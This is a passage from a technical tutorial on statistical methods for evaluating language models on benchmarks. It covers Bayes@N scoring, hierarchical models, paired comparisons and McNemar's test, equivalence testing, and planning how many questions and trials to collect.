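For right-or-wrong grading, a question with $c_\alpha$ correct answers has a posterior mean of $(1+c_\alpha)/(N+2)$. Write $a$ for the average accuracy, so that the mean of $c_\alpha$ over the questions is $Na$. Averaging over the questions then gives

$$\mu=\frac{1+Na}{N+2}.$$

This increases linearly with $a$, so Bayes@N ranks models exactly as average accuracy does if they all get the same number of trials.

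A model's Bayes@N score can be far from its average accuracy. Suppose a model gets four trials on each of 30 questions and is always right on 27 of them and always wrong on the other three. Its average accuracy is 90%, but its Bayes@N score is (1 + 3.6)/6, or 76.7%. Every question has posterior parameters of 5 and 1, which gives the overall score a standard deviation of 2.6 points. The 95% credible interval runs from about 72% to 82%, which excludes the observed 90%.

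Giving each question its own uniform prior strongly favors benchmark scores near 50%. With 30 questions, the prior standard deviation of the mean score is only 5.3 points, so before seeing any answers the analyst is in effect about 95% sure that the model will score between 40% and 60%. Hariri and colleagues support the uniform prior with the coverage results of Bowyer and colleagues, but those results came from a single uniform prior on the overall success rate. A separate prior for every question is a much stronger assumption, and it fits poorly when models get most questions either always right or always wrong, as Zhou and colleagues found for programming problems.

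Adding questions makes the problem worse. With 300 questions and the same pattern of results, the score stays at 76.7% while the interval narrows to 75.1%–78.3%. Adding trials helps, and with 80 per question the score is 89.0%. The pull can also make the ranking differ from the ranking by average accuracy when models get different numbers of trials. A model that averages 85% over 16 trials scores 81.1%, ahead of one that averages 90% over four.

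Hariri and colleagues give a way back to the ordinary average. Solving the formula above for $a$ stretches the scale by a factor of $(N+2)/N$, or $(1+C+N)/N$ for graded answers, so the standard deviation grows by the same factor:

$$\sigma_{\text{avg}}=\frac{1+C+N}{N}\,\sigma.$$

In the example, 2.6 points become 3.9, and the interval around the average is 90% plus or minus 7.6 points, or 82.4% to 97.6%. It is no longer a credible interval under the original prior, but it works as a cautious confidence interval for the fixed-benchmark mean. For a question with success probability $p$, the true variance of the average is $p(1-p)/N$. The expected value of the rescaled variance exceeds this by

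$$\frac{N+1-4Np(1-p)}{N^2(N+3)},$$

which is always positive because $p(1-p)$ is at most 1/4. The excess is largest for questions that the model always or never solves. Near the ends of the scale the interval can still leave the possible range. If the model had answered all 30 questions correctly every time, the upper limit would be 107.6%.

For a right-or-wrong benchmark, an evaluator should report the average with the rescaled interval. If a model got 90% of its answers right and its reported score is 76.7%, readers will think the score is a mistake.

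### How soon do rankings settle?

To compare Bayes@N with pass@k, Hariri and colleagues ran 11 models on four mathematics competitions of 30 questions each, with 80 trials per question. The competitions were AIME'24, AIME'25, HMMT'25 (the Harvard-MIT tournament) and BrUMO'25 (Brown University's olympiad). They used the Bayes@N ranking of the models over all 80 trials as the reference. They then resampled the trials 100,000 times and recorded how many trials each method needed before its ranking matched the reference and stopped changing.

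| Competition | Bayes@N, mean trials | Best pass@k, mean trials |
|---|---|---|
| HMMT'25 | 44.2 | about 69.5 |
| BrUMO'25 | 27.1 | about 48.5 |

In experiments by Hariri and colleagues, model rankings based on pass@k often failed to settle within 80 trials on AIME'24, while those based on Bayes@N did settle. On AIME'25, the Bayes@N ranking failed to settle according to the paper's main text, but settled according to a figure caption. When they raised the number of models to 20, no ranking settled on any of the four competitions.

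A single pair of closely matched models can prevent two rankings from matching exactly. In a simulation with two models whose true scores were 60.8% and 62.1%, 80 trials on each of 30 questions put them in the right order only 83.7% of the time. Reaching about 95% took 199 trials per question. Approximate agreement takes far fewer trials. Kendall's $\tau$, a rank correlation that is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones, passed 0.90 within ten trials on all four competitions.

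The comparison may favor Bayes@N over Pass@k, because the reference is Bayes@N's own ranking at 80 trials. Hariri and colleagues address this with a simulation of 11 invented models whose success probabilities they set themselves, so that the true order was known. Bayes@N again recovered the order in fewer trials, so its advantage doesn't come merely from using the same 80 trials twice. But the simulation ranked models by mean success probability, which is what average accuracy measures. That is the wrong order for someone who wants to know which model is most likely to succeed within eight attempts, as models A and B showed.

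In a follow-up, *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling*, Hariri, Hinczewski and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that ranking methods have no universal reference. They test 72 methods on 20 models in the same four competitions, comparing each method's ranking with the ranking by average accuracy and with the method's own ranking at 80 trials. With all 80 trials, the choice of method made little difference. The average $\tau$ with the accuracy ranking was 0.93 to 0.95, and between 19 and 34 methods reproduced that ranking exactly, depending on the competition. Pass@2 had a $\tau$ of only 0.937 on HMMT'25, so part of its "slow convergence" there may be a real difference in what it measures.

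A Rasch model estimates an ability for each language model and a difficulty for each question. With a single trial per question, a version that ranked language models by the lower end of the interval for their ability predicted its own final ranking better than the other methods predicted theirs on three of the four competitions. Pass@k was not included in that test because it needs at least two trials to differ from average accuracy.

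The experiments are good evidence against using pass@k as a substitute for average accuracy, but they provide little evidence about evaluations meant to measure pass@k itself. The faster convergence doesn't come from Bayesian statistics, since the plain average gives the same ranking at every number of trials. Bayes@N adds the interval, which Hariri and colleagues use to decide whether a difference is real and when to stop sampling. They call a difference real only when two intervals don't overlap. Later sections discuss both uses.

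### Borrowing results from related models

The uniform prior doesn't include what an evaluator already knows. A new version of a model usually resembles the old one, and a compressed model resembles the original. Bayes@N can use results from the earlier model by adding $D$ of its trials per question to the counts. With right-or-wrong grading, a question with $d$ successes in those trials and $c$ successes in $N$ new ones has a posterior mean of $(1+d+c)/(2+D+N)$.

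Hariri and colleagues tested this on eight invented models and 50,000 sets of random updates to them. The updates changed the true ranking in about 86% of cases, though the old and new rankings remained similar (average $\tau$ of 0.88). Using between 1 and 16 earlier trials per question improved the ranking when there were few new trials. As new trials accumulated, the largest numbers of earlier trials made the ranking worse than using none, because the old results kept outweighing the new ones. There is no established rule for choosing $D$.

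The follow-up tried a similar idea on real models, adding one answer per question at temperature zero to the ordinary random trials. With a single random trial, this reduced the spread in ranking quality by 16% to 52%. The average $\tau$ with the accuracy ranking rose by 0.008 to 0.049 on three competitions but fell by 0.022 on HMMT'25, the hardest of the four. Models that did well at temperature zero were not always those that did well with random sampling, and the agreement between the two was weakest on HMMT'25. Hariri and colleagues advise checking that agreement on a small pilot sample first, and otherwise keeping the uniform prior.

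An analyst can also put the earlier result into a prior for the overall success rate. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) does this on the *logit* scale, where a probability $p$ becomes $\ln(p/(1-p))$. A model that scored 75% last time gets a normal prior centred on 1.1, the logit of 75%, with a standard deviation of 1.5, which gives a wide 95% range of about 14% to 98%. According to the paper, new data override a badly placed prior within roughly 10 to 20 questions. A single overall prior is much safer than a separate prior for every question, because its influence fades as the benchmark grows.

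### Estimating questions, tasks and models together

A *hierarchical model* estimates much of its prior from the data. It treats the success rates of individual questions as draws from a common distribution, and estimates the centre and spread of that distribution along with the rates. It can have more levels, with questions grouped into tasks and tasks into subject areas. The Beta-binomial model for grouped questions in the previous section is a simple case.

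The common distribution removes the pull toward 50%. Suppose the success rates of the model in the earlier example follow a Beta(0.9, 0.1) distribution across questions, which has a mean of 90% and most of its probability near 0 and 1. A question with four correct answers out of four then has an estimated rate of 4.9/5, or 98%, and a question with none out of four has an estimated rate of 0.9/5, or 18%. Each question's estimate moves toward the group's mean, but the average over the benchmark stays at 90%. The centre of the common distribution also estimates the population mean, so a hierarchical model can account for the variation between questions that Bayes@N leaves out.

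Statisticians call the movement *shrinkage*, and its size depends on how much data each part has. In a simple normal approximation, the estimate for one task is

$$B\,\hat p_{\text{task}}+(1-B)\,\hat p_{\text{group}},\qquad B=\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\mathrm{SE}^2},$$

where $\tau$ is now the standard deviation of true scores between tasks and SE is the standard error of the task's own score. Suppose the tasks average 60% with a $\tau$ of 10 points, and a model scores 90% on one of them. If that task has only ten questions, its standard error is about 15.5 points and the estimate falls to 69%. If it has a thousand questions, the estimate is 89%. The method trusts a surprising result on a small task only as far as the spread of the other tasks makes it plausible.

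*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) provides software for hierarchical Bayesian models, developed at the UK AI Security Institute. The software works on the logit scale. These models have no closed formula like that of Bayes@N, so it draws thousands of samples from the posterior. In one analysis, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. Its estimated accuracy was 47% on coding (95% interval 44% to 49%) and 84% on reasoning (83% to 85%). Pooling all the answers gives about 78%, because most questions test reasoning. The hierarchical estimate of overall performance was midway between the two areas.

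For a score of 47% on 1,257 questions, an ordinary 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, from 44.2% to 49.8%. This is nearly the same as the Bayesian interval reported by Luettgau and colleagues. They argue that ordinary error bars overstate the certainty here, but their chart compares the Bayesian intervals with single standard errors, which are much narrower. With thousands of questions in each area, the hierarchical model added little to the separate scores. A plain average of the two scores would also have prevented the larger area from dominating.

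Luettgau and colleagues' analysis of GAIA, a benchmark of 165 tasks for AI agents, is stronger evidence for the Beta-binomial model. Four language models made up to ten attempts at each task, two of them at several levels of reasoning effort, for 11,650 results in all. On most tasks the success rate was 0 or 1. Luettgau and colleagues compared a binomial model with a Beta-binomial one that treated each task as a group. The Beta-binomial model did better on a criterion that estimates how well a statistical model would predict new data. Under that model, more reasoning effort helped OpenAI's o3-mini at every level of difficulty, but helped o1 only on the easy and medium-difficulty tasks.

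*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* reports that hierarchical estimates of the effect of reasoning were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than those from a bootstrap that resamples whole groups. This stability helps when each attempt is expensive. But pulling every estimate toward the group average can produce such stability while making an exceptional task look ordinary. An analyst should therefore check that the conclusions hold under different priors for the spread between groups, especially when there are only two or three groups to estimate it from.

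Hierarchical models can also reveal variation that simpler ones miss. A basic Rasch model predicts the probability of success from a language model's ability and a task's difficulty, and assumes that repeated results vary only as much as coin tosses with that probability would. In *Benchmarks as Random Variables*, Buran and Čadek added a parameter for extra variation, which markedly improved the fit on AIME 2025 and on Toolathlon, a tool-use benchmark. The rankings barely changed, with a correlation of at least 0.995, but the standard approaches had substantially underestimated the uncertainty.

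## When is a difference between two models established?

Suppose two models answer the same 200 questions once each. Model A gets 70% right and model B gets 62%. The normal approximation gives 95% intervals of 63.6% to 76.4% for A and 55.3% to 68.7% for B. Some evaluators would call A better only if these intervals did not overlap. Others compute a single interval for the difference and check whether it excludes zero, or calculate the probability that A is better. A buyer may also want evidence that the difference is large enough to matter.

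These criteria can disagree about the same data. If the errors in the two scores are independent, their variances add, so the standard error of the difference is

$$\mathrm{SE}_{A-B}=\sqrt{\mathrm{SE}_A^2+\mathrm{SE}_B^2},$$

or 4.7 points here. The lead divided by its standard error is the *z-score*, here 1.7. The table gives the lead that A would need under each criterion. The last row also uses the models' results on each question, which appear further down.

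| Criterion | Lead needed | Is 8 points enough? |
|---|---|---|
| The two 95% intervals don't overlap | 13.1 points | No |
| The unpaired 95% interval for the difference excludes zero | 9.3 points | No |
| A is better with 95% probability, unpaired | 7.8 points | Yes |
| The paired 95% interval for the difference excludes zero | 6.4 points | Yes |

### Why non-overlap is so strict

If both scores have the same standard error, their 95% intervals separate once the lead exceeds 2 × 1.96 = 3.92 standard errors. But the standard error of the difference is only $\sqrt2$ times that of one score, so the intervals separate at

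$$z=\frac{3.92}{\sqrt2}=2.77 .$$

Two equally good models would produce a gap that large, in one direction or the other, about 0.6% of the time. An evaluator who thinks the rule has a 5% error rate is therefore using a test about nine times as strict. Simulations in *Multisensory integration of stimulus-driven and goal-driven signals during urgent saccadic choices*, a neuroscience paper, agree with this calculation. When two 95% intervals just touched, the p-value was between 0.001 and 0.01. (The *p-value* is the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if there were no true difference.)

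Because the non-overlap rule is this strict, it misses some real differences. If a true difference is large enough for the ordinary 5% test to detect it 80% of the time, the non-overlap rule detects it only about half the time. Overlapping intervals therefore don't rule out a difference, although separate intervals do establish one. According to *Beliefs about Lying and Spreading of Dishonesty*, a paper on dice experiments, non-overlap on a chart corresponds to a 5% test if the chart shows 83% intervals and the standard errors are equal.

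Hariri and colleagues recommend the non-overlap rule for Bayes@N in their introduction, but use a much looser rule in their method section. They calculate the probability that the observed order of two models is correct, and equate $z=1.645$ with 95% confidence in the ranking. With accurate standard errors, two equally good models would pass that threshold in one direction or the other 10% of the time. For the closely matched pair in their simulation, the average z-score reached 1.645 after about 199 trials per question and 1.96 after about 285. Since z grows with the square root of the number of trials, the two intervals would stop overlapping after about 570.

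The ranking confidence is a *posterior probability of superiority*. Bowyer and colleagues calculate it for two separately tested models by drawing 2,000 success rates from each model's Beta posterior and counting how often model A's is higher. If A scores 70% and B scores 62% on 200 questions, the probability is just over 95%. Most readers want this probability, and a confidence interval can't provide it. But with a uniform prior and a reasonably large benchmark, it is close to one minus half the two-sided p-value. A 95% probability of superiority therefore corresponds to a p-value of about 10%, and an evaluator who wants the usual 5% standard should require 97.5%.

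### Comparing the models question by question

The calculations so far treat the two scores as if they came from different sets of questions. When both models answer the same questions, a hard selection lowers both scores, and much of that error cancels in the difference. To take advantage of this, the analyst computes the paired difference $d_i=s_{A,i}-s_{B,i}$ on every question and uses the standard error of its average:

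$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{paired}}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_i(d_i-\bar d)^2}.$$

To see where the saving comes from, split each score into the model's average $x$ on the question and the chance deviation $\varepsilon$ of the trial, as before. Then

$$d_i=(x_{A,i}-x_{B,i})+(\varepsilon_{A,i}-\varepsilon_{B,i}).$$

The two models' chance deviations are independent, so only the $x$ terms can be correlated. Write $V_A$ and $V_B$ for the variances of $x_A$ and $x_B$ across questions, and $C_{AB}$ for their covariance. With $K$ trials per question for each model, the variance of the average difference is

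$$\frac{V_A+V_B-2C_{AB}+\big(E[\sigma_A^2]+E[\sigma_B^2]\big)/K}{n}.$$

The unpaired formula lacks the covariance term. In Miller's example, both models' $x$ values are uniform between 0 and 1 with a correlation of 0.5, and the scores have no trial error. Each variance is 1/12 and the covariance is 1/24. Pairing therefore reduces the variance per question from 1/6 to 1/12, a saving of one half. (Miller gives 1/9 and one third, but subtracting twice the covariance from 1/6 leaves 1/12.)

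This benefit of pairing applies only to the population mean. For the fixed-benchmark mean, the terms involving $x$ are again zero, leaving only the trial errors. These are independent, as Wang also shows, so pairing does not reduce the variance. The next table extends Miller's example to right-or-wrong answers on 100 questions.

| Trials per question | Population mean, unpaired | Population mean, paired | Fixed-benchmark mean |
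|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.1 points | 6.5 points | 5.8 points |
| 10 | 4.5 points | 3.4 points | 1.8 points |
| Unlimited | 4.1 points | 2.9 points | 0 |

With one trial per question, pairing reduces the variance per question by only a sixth, from 1/2 to 5/12, because most of the variance is trial error. Averaging over trials increases the proportion that pairing can remove. For two models near 50% on HumanEval, Wang reports that an unpaired comparison typically needs a gap of 11 points for a p-value below 5%. Pairing or averaging alone reduces this to 8 points, and using both reduces it to between 2 and 4.

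Wang also used SWE-bench Verified to compare two training runs that started from the same checkpoint. One run was ahead throughout, but an unpaired analysis could not distinguish the lead from chance. A paired analysis gave a z-score of 1.7, which rose to 3.5 when Wang also averaged each question's results over five consecutive checkpoints.

From more than 100,000 pairs of models, Wang derives a rule of thumb for evaluations with one trial per question, which is that the paired standard error of a difference is usually about the same as the standard error of one model's score. The reason is visible in a formula from Miller:

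$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{paired}}=\sqrt{\mathrm{SE}_A^2+\mathrm{SE}_B^2-2r\,\mathrm{SE}_A\mathrm{SE}_B},$$

where $r$ is the correlation between the two models' scores across questions. If the standard errors are equal and $r$ is 0.5, the result equals either one. Developers who publish $r$ along with their scores let readers do a paired comparison without the individual answers. For questions in groups, Miller adds up the paired differences within each group before squaring them, as in the clustered formula for a single score.

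### Counting disagreements

With right-or-wrong grading and one trial per question, the whole comparison fits into four counts. Suppose the two models in the opening example had these results:

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **A right** | 110 | 30 |
| **A wrong** | 14 | 46 |

Models A and B agree on 156 of the 200 questions, so A's lead comes entirely from the other 44. A wins 30 of these and B wins 14, which gives A a lead of 16/200, or 8 points. The correlation between the scores is 0.52, and the paired standard error is 3.3 points. The paired 95% interval for the difference therefore runs from 1.6 to 14.4 points and excludes zero, while the unpaired interval runs from −1.3 to 17.3 points and includes it.

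*McNemar's test*, from 1947, uses only the disagreements. If the models are equally good, each disagreement is equally likely to favour either one, like the toss of a fair coin. Writing $b$ and $c$ for the two models' wins, the original version compares

$$\frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}=\frac{16^2}{44}=5.8$$

with 3.84, the 5% threshold. The exact version calculates the probability that 44 tosses split at least as unevenly as 30 to 14, which is 2.3%.

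*When LLMs get significantly worse* uses a one-sided version of the exact test to check whether optimizing a model to run faster has made it less accurate. The optimized model usually agrees with the original on most questions. If both score about 50% and disagree on 10% of the questions, treating their results as independent makes the standard error of the difference about 2.2 times too large. A version of Llama 3.1 8B that stored some intermediate results at lower precision scored 0.79 points lower than the original over several benchmarks, and the test gave a p-value of about 0.00002.

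On small benchmarks, the test requires a large lead. Five disagreements that all favour one model give a two-sided p-value of 6.3%, and six give 3.1%. On a 30-question mathematics competition with one trial per question, a model must therefore lead by at least 20 percentage points, even if it correctly answers every question that its rival does.

A large benchmark can leave little doubt that one model outperforms another. In *IRC-Bench* (2026), which tests whether models can identify what a person is reminiscing about, GPT-4o solved 892 items that Llama 8B missed, while Llama 8B solved 203 that GPT-4o missed. On *DRBENCHER* (2026), a smaller benchmark of 268 questions for research agents, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 20.1%, well ahead of GPT-5.2 at 10.6% (p below 0.001), but its lead over Gemini Flash at 18.4% could easily be chance (p = 0.24).

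McNemar's test needs a single right-or-wrong result per question, so the DRBENCHER comparison used the majority result of three runs. This changes what the test measures, because a model that answers a question correctly 60% of the time has a correct majority result 65% of the time, and one that answers correctly 20% of the time has a correct majority result only 10% of the time.

A *permutation test* works with average or graded scores directly. The version in the *evalci* software library (Chandrahas, 2026) keeps the size of each paired difference, flips its sign at random and recalculates the average. After many repetitions, the p-value is the share of averages at least as far from zero as the observed one. With right-or-wrong results, only the 44 disagreements have a sign to flip, so the exact permutation test is the same as the exact McNemar test. With several trials per question, the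 analyst can use each model's average on the question instead of reducing it to a majority vote.

### Comparisons on small benchmarks

On small benchmarks, the normal approximation is as unreliable for differences between models as it is for single scores. Bowyer and colleagues repeated their simulations with pairs of models at 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. When the two models answered separately, the approximation's intervals on the smaller benchmarks contained the true difference far less often than their stated confidence level implies.

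For example, if A gets 20 of 20 questions right and B gets 16, the normal formula gives A no uncertainty at all. The interval for the difference runs from 2.5 to 37.5 points, which suggests that A is better. A method from Newcombe avoids this by combining the two models' Wilson intervals. If these run from $l_A$ to $u_A$ and from $l_B$ to $u_B$, the interval for the difference runs from

$$(\hat p_A-\hat p_B)-\sqrt{(\hat p_A-l_A)^2+(u_B-\hat p_B)^2}$$

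to

$$(\hat p_A-\hat p_B)+\sqrt{(u_A-\hat p_A)^2+(\hat p_B-l_B)^2}.$$

In the example, this gives an interval from just below zero to 41.6 points, so we can't quite conclude that A is better. Bowyer and colleagues accept that Newcombe's method is better than the normal approximation but consider it harder to implement, although it takes two lines of code once the Wilson limits are known.

They also tested intervals for the *odds ratio*. A model's odds are its success rate divided by its failure rate, so the odds ratio is 1 when two models are equally good. Intervals from the standard method, which is based on Fisher's exact test, never have less than the stated coverage, but they are too wide. Their upper limit is infinite whenever A gets everything right or B gets everything wrong, which happened in 43.5% of the simulations with three questions and 17% of those with ten. Credible intervals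 from the two Beta posteriors had close to the stated coverage at every sample size, both for the difference and for the odds ratio.

When two language models answer the same questions, Bowyer and colleagues use a Bayesian model that allows their results to be correlated. It assigns each question two correlated, normally distributed numbers, one for each language model. A language model answers correctly if its number is positive, so the mean of that number determines its success rate. The analyst draws combinations of two success rates and a correlation from their priors, then weights and resamples them as in the Beta-binomial method for grouped questions. The prior for the correlation favours positive values because the same questions tend to be hard for different language models.

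In the paired simulations, all the non-Bayesian intervals had much too little coverage on small benchmarks. As with single scores, the tests with fixed true scores are more informative. Bowyer and colleagues fixed A's true score at 50%, 80% or 95% and set B's equal to it, 3 points lower or 8 points lower. When the models were equal, the paired normal and Bayesian intervals had similar coverage. As the difference grew, the Bayesian intervals had better coverage than the normal ones.

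The normal interval's good result for equal models is probably misleading. If two models get the same questions right, every paired difference is zero and the interval contains only zero. Two models that disagree on 5% of all questions have a 21% chance of never disagreeing on a random sample of 30. The interval is then correct only if the models are equally good.

A simpler Bayesian analysis puts a uniform Dirichlet prior on the four cells of the table. With 30 wins for A and 14 for B, it gives a 99.2% probability that A is better, compared with just over 95% when the analyst ignores the pairing. Bowyer and colleagues consider the unpaired analysis a reasonable alternative because it is easy, but on data like these it discards most of the evidence. For a few hundred questions with dozens of disagreements, the ordinary paired interval is adequate. With fewer disagreements, an evaluator should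 use the exact McNemar test or a paired Bayesian model.

### Showing that two models are about equal

Failing to find a difference between two models doesn't show that they are equal. If two models each score 80% on separate sets of 20 questions, the 95% interval for their difference is about plus or minus 25 percentage points. An evaluator could make almost any pair of models look equal by asking few enough questions.

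To show equality, the evaluator first declares a margin $m$, the largest difference that would not matter in practice. The range from $-m$ to $+m$ is the *region of practical equivalence*. The evaluator then runs *two one-sided tests* (TOST). One tests the hypothesis that A is worse than B by at least $m$, and the other tests the hypothesis that A is better by at least $m$. If both hypotheses are rejected at the 5% level, the evaluator concludes that the models are equivalent within the margin. Both are rejected exactly when the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between $-m$ and $+m$. The interval is 90% because each test leaves 5% at one end, and the overall error rate stays at 5% because the true difference can't lie beyond both ends at once.

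A Bayesian analyst can instead report the posterior probability that the difference lies in the region.

Claims of equivalence are common for compressed models, which store their parameters with fewer bits to save memory. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, audited 16 such claims from papers, model cards and software documentation. None came with a numerical margin declared beforehand or with the individual results on the tasks involved.

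Singh's own experiment shows how little a small gap can prove. Two 4-bit versions of the model Qwen2.5-7B, made with the compression methods GPTQ and AWQ, scored 74.28% and 73.70% on 1,000 school mathematics problems, averaged over five compression runs. Behind this gap of 0.58 points, the two versions disagreed on 17.7% of the problems, with almost equal numbers favouring each. The 95% interval for the difference ran from −2.24 to +1.34 points, so there was no evidence that either version was better. But the interval also extends beyond 2 points, and Singh calculates that an equivalence test with a margin of 2 points would need about 2,730 problems, even if the true difference were zero. (The next section covers such calculations.)

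A significant difference between one GPTQ model and one AWQ model is weak evidence about the methods in general. Both methods use a small sample of text to set their parameters, and changing that sample reversed their ranking in 5 of the 8 combinations of model and benchmark that Singh tested.

Two models can have the same average score and still behave differently. Among 1,707 comparisons that Singh collected from public results, 145 had exactly the same accuracy before and after compression. In 128 of these, the compressed model got a different set of questions right than the original did. A user who depends on particular answers should look at the disagreement rate as well as the difference in scores.

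The equivalence margin must suit the purpose of the comparison. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) uses a margin of 5 points to test whether eight top-scoring models are equivalent, because the next group of models scored 30 to 48 points lower. It also reports results for margins of 3 and 7 points. This reasoning works for deciding whether the eight models belong in one group, but not for choosing which of them to buy, since a 4-point difference might decide that choice.

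Choosing the margin after seeing the results makes the test circular, because some margin will always be wide enough for the results to pass. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) reports the smallest margin at which its data would have passed, but treats it only as a bound on the size of the effect. The paper classes one replication as inconclusive because its sample of 33 could rule out only effects larger than 0.43 standard deviations.

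### Differences too small to matter

A statistically significant difference can be too small to matter in practice. In *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026), listeners rated the output of a small model and of GPT-4o mini on a five-point scale. The 90% interval for the difference ran from +0.002 to +0.229, which excludes zero but lies within the declared margin of 0.25. On *NOLLI* (2026), a set of puzzles in English and Korean, four models did measurably better in one language than in the other, but by at most 4.8 points, within a margin of 10. That margin is generous, since developers often advertise much smaller leads between models.

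With enough questions, almost any difference becomes significant. Suppose a company tests a cheaper version of its model on 100,000 past customer queries. The two versions disagree on 2,000 of them, and the old one is right on 1,050 of those and the new one on 950. The old version leads by 0.1 points, with a paired standard error of 0.045 points, a z-score of 2.2 and a p-value of 2.5%. The 95% interval runs from 0.01 to 0.19 points. The probability that the old version is better is about 99%, but it gives only one more correct answer per thousand queries. If the company had declared an equivalence margin of 1 point, it could conclude from the same data that the versions are equivalent, and the cheaper one would be the sensible choice.

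Whether a difference of 0.1 points matters depends on how serious an error is. If the queries were requests for medical doses and the old version made a dangerous mistake on 0.1% of them, an increase of the same 0.1 points would double the number of dangerous mistakes.

To show that a difference is large enough to matter, an evaluator should check that the whole interval lies above the required margin, not just above zero. In the example with 200 questions, A's lead of 8 points has a paired interval from 1.6 to 14.4. If switching to A is worthwhile only for a gain of at least 5 points, the data establish that A is better, but not by enough to justify switching. With a flat prior, the probability that the gain exceeds 5 points is about 82%.

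All these error rates apply to one planned comparison of two models, evaluated once. Comparing many models or checking results repeatedly during a run raises the chance of a false finding, as later sections explain. The intervals also cover only chance variation in questions and answers. In Singh's small study of one model on the same school mathematics problems, changing only the rule for extracting the final answer from the model's text raised the score from 23.2% to 56.6%. Two models that are equally good at mathematics could therefore differ by 30 points, with a tiny p-value, if they were tested with different extraction rules.

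## How many questions and trials should be planned in advance?

An evaluator can also use the standard error formulas to calculate how many questions and trials to collect, given how narrow an interval should be or how small a difference the evaluation should detect.

### Planning for an interval of a given width

Suppose a 95% interval should extend at most $h$ on either side of the score, with one trial per question. Setting $h$ equal to 1.96 standard errors and solving for the number of questions gives

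$$n=\frac{1.96^2\,p(1-p)}{h^2}.$$

An interval of ±2.5 points requires 1,537 independent questions if the model's accuracy is 50%, and 554 if it is 90%. Halving the width requires four times as many. If the questions come in groups, the evaluator multiplies this number by the factor $1+\rho(B-1)$ from the section on single scores. With five questions per passage and a correlation of 0.3, the requirement rises from 1,537 questions to 3,381.

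The formula requires a value for the accuracy $p$, which is unknown before the evaluation. Assuming 50% is safe, because $p(1-p)$ is largest there, but it can be wasteful. If the model scores 90%, the 1,537 questions give an interval of ±1.5 points, when 554 would have been enough for the planned ±2.5. If an evaluator instead assumes 90% and uses 554 questions, but the model scores 50%, the interval is ±4.2 points. Avoiding both problems is the main reason to let the sample size depend on the results, as later sections describe.

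### Planning to detect a difference

Planning a comparison of two models requires three inputs. The *significance level* is the probability of declaring a difference between two equally good models, usually 5%. *Power* is the probability of detecting a true difference of a given size, usually 80%. The *minimum detectable effect*, $\delta$, is the smallest true difference that the evaluation detects with that power.

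At the 5% level, the test declares a difference when the observed gap exceeds 1.96 standard errors. If the true difference is exactly that large, the observed gap falls short about half the time, so the power is only 50%. For 80% power, the true difference must be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.80 in total. Putting the paired standard error into this condition and solving for $n$ gives Miller's formula:

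$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big(\omega^2+\sigma_A^2/K_A+\sigma_B^2/K_B\big)}{\delta^2}.$$

Here $\omega^2$ is the variance across questions of $x_A-x_B$, the difference between the two models' long-run averages on a question. Models A and B have average trial variances $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ and answer each question $K_A$ and $K_B$ times, respectively.

In Miller's first example, $\omega^2$ is 1/9 and the scores have no trial error, as when the evaluator reads the probability of the correct answer directly from the model. Detecting a difference of 3 points then takes 7.85 × (1/9) / 0.03² = 969 questions, and Miller concludes that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000. The second example has 198 questions with right-or-wrong answers and a trial variance of 1/6 for each model. With one trial per question, the minimum detectable effect is 13.2 points, and with ten it is 7.5. (More exact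 arithmetic gives 13.3 and 7.6.)

For the correlation of 0.5 that Miller assumes, $\omega^2$ should be 1/12, as the previous section showed, but this slip matters much less than whether the scores contain trial error:

| | $\omega^2=1/9$ | $\omega^2=1/12$ |
|---|---|---|
| Questions to detect 3 points, no trial error | 969 | 727 |
| Questions to detect 3 points, one trial each | 3,876 | 3,634 |
| Detectable effect, 198 questions, 1 trial each | 13.3 points | 12.9 points |
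| Detectable effect, 198 questions, 10 trials each | 7.6 points | 6.8 points |

With single sampled answers, a benchmark of 1,000 questions could reliably detect a difference of about 6 points in this example, not 3.

An evaluator with no earlier data can plan with Wang's rule of thumb that the paired standard error is about as large as the standard error of one model's score. The number of questions is then $7.85\,p(1-p)/\delta^2$. For two models near 50% accuracy, with one trial per question, the rule gives these minimum detectable effects:

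| Benchmark | Questions | Minimum detectable effect |
|---|---|---|
| AIME'24 | 30 | 25.6 points |
| HumanEval | 164 | 10.9 points |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 6.3 points |
| MATH | 5,000 | 2.0 points |

The rule amounts to assuming a correlation of about 0.5 between the models' scores. Anthropic reports correlations of 0.3 to 0.7 between frontier models on popular benchmarks. When both models' accuracy is near 50%, detecting a 3-point difference between them takes 1,309 questions if the correlation is 0.7 and 3,053 if it is 0.3.

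How much of an existing benchmark an evaluator can leave out depends on the benchmark and on how large a lead matters. *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?* (2026) replayed comparisons of agents on part of each benchmark and checked the results against the decisions from the full set. 15% of the tasks were enough on AppWorld, which tests agents on everyday apps, but SWE-bench Verified needed 90%. On SWE-bench Lite, 27% of the comparisons were unresolved even with 95% of the tasks, but 35% of the tasks were enough when the threshold for a lead was raised from zero to 10 points.

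### New questions or more trials?

If a model's success probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, giving each question $K$ trials instead of one multiplies the variance of the score by $(1+2/K)/3$. The table compares this with using the same total number of answers on new questions to estimate the population mean.

| Answers, relative to one per question | Variance reduction from repeating questions | Variance reduction from new questions |
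|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 4 times | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| 6 times | 5/9 | 5/6 |
| Unlimited | 2/3 | 1 |

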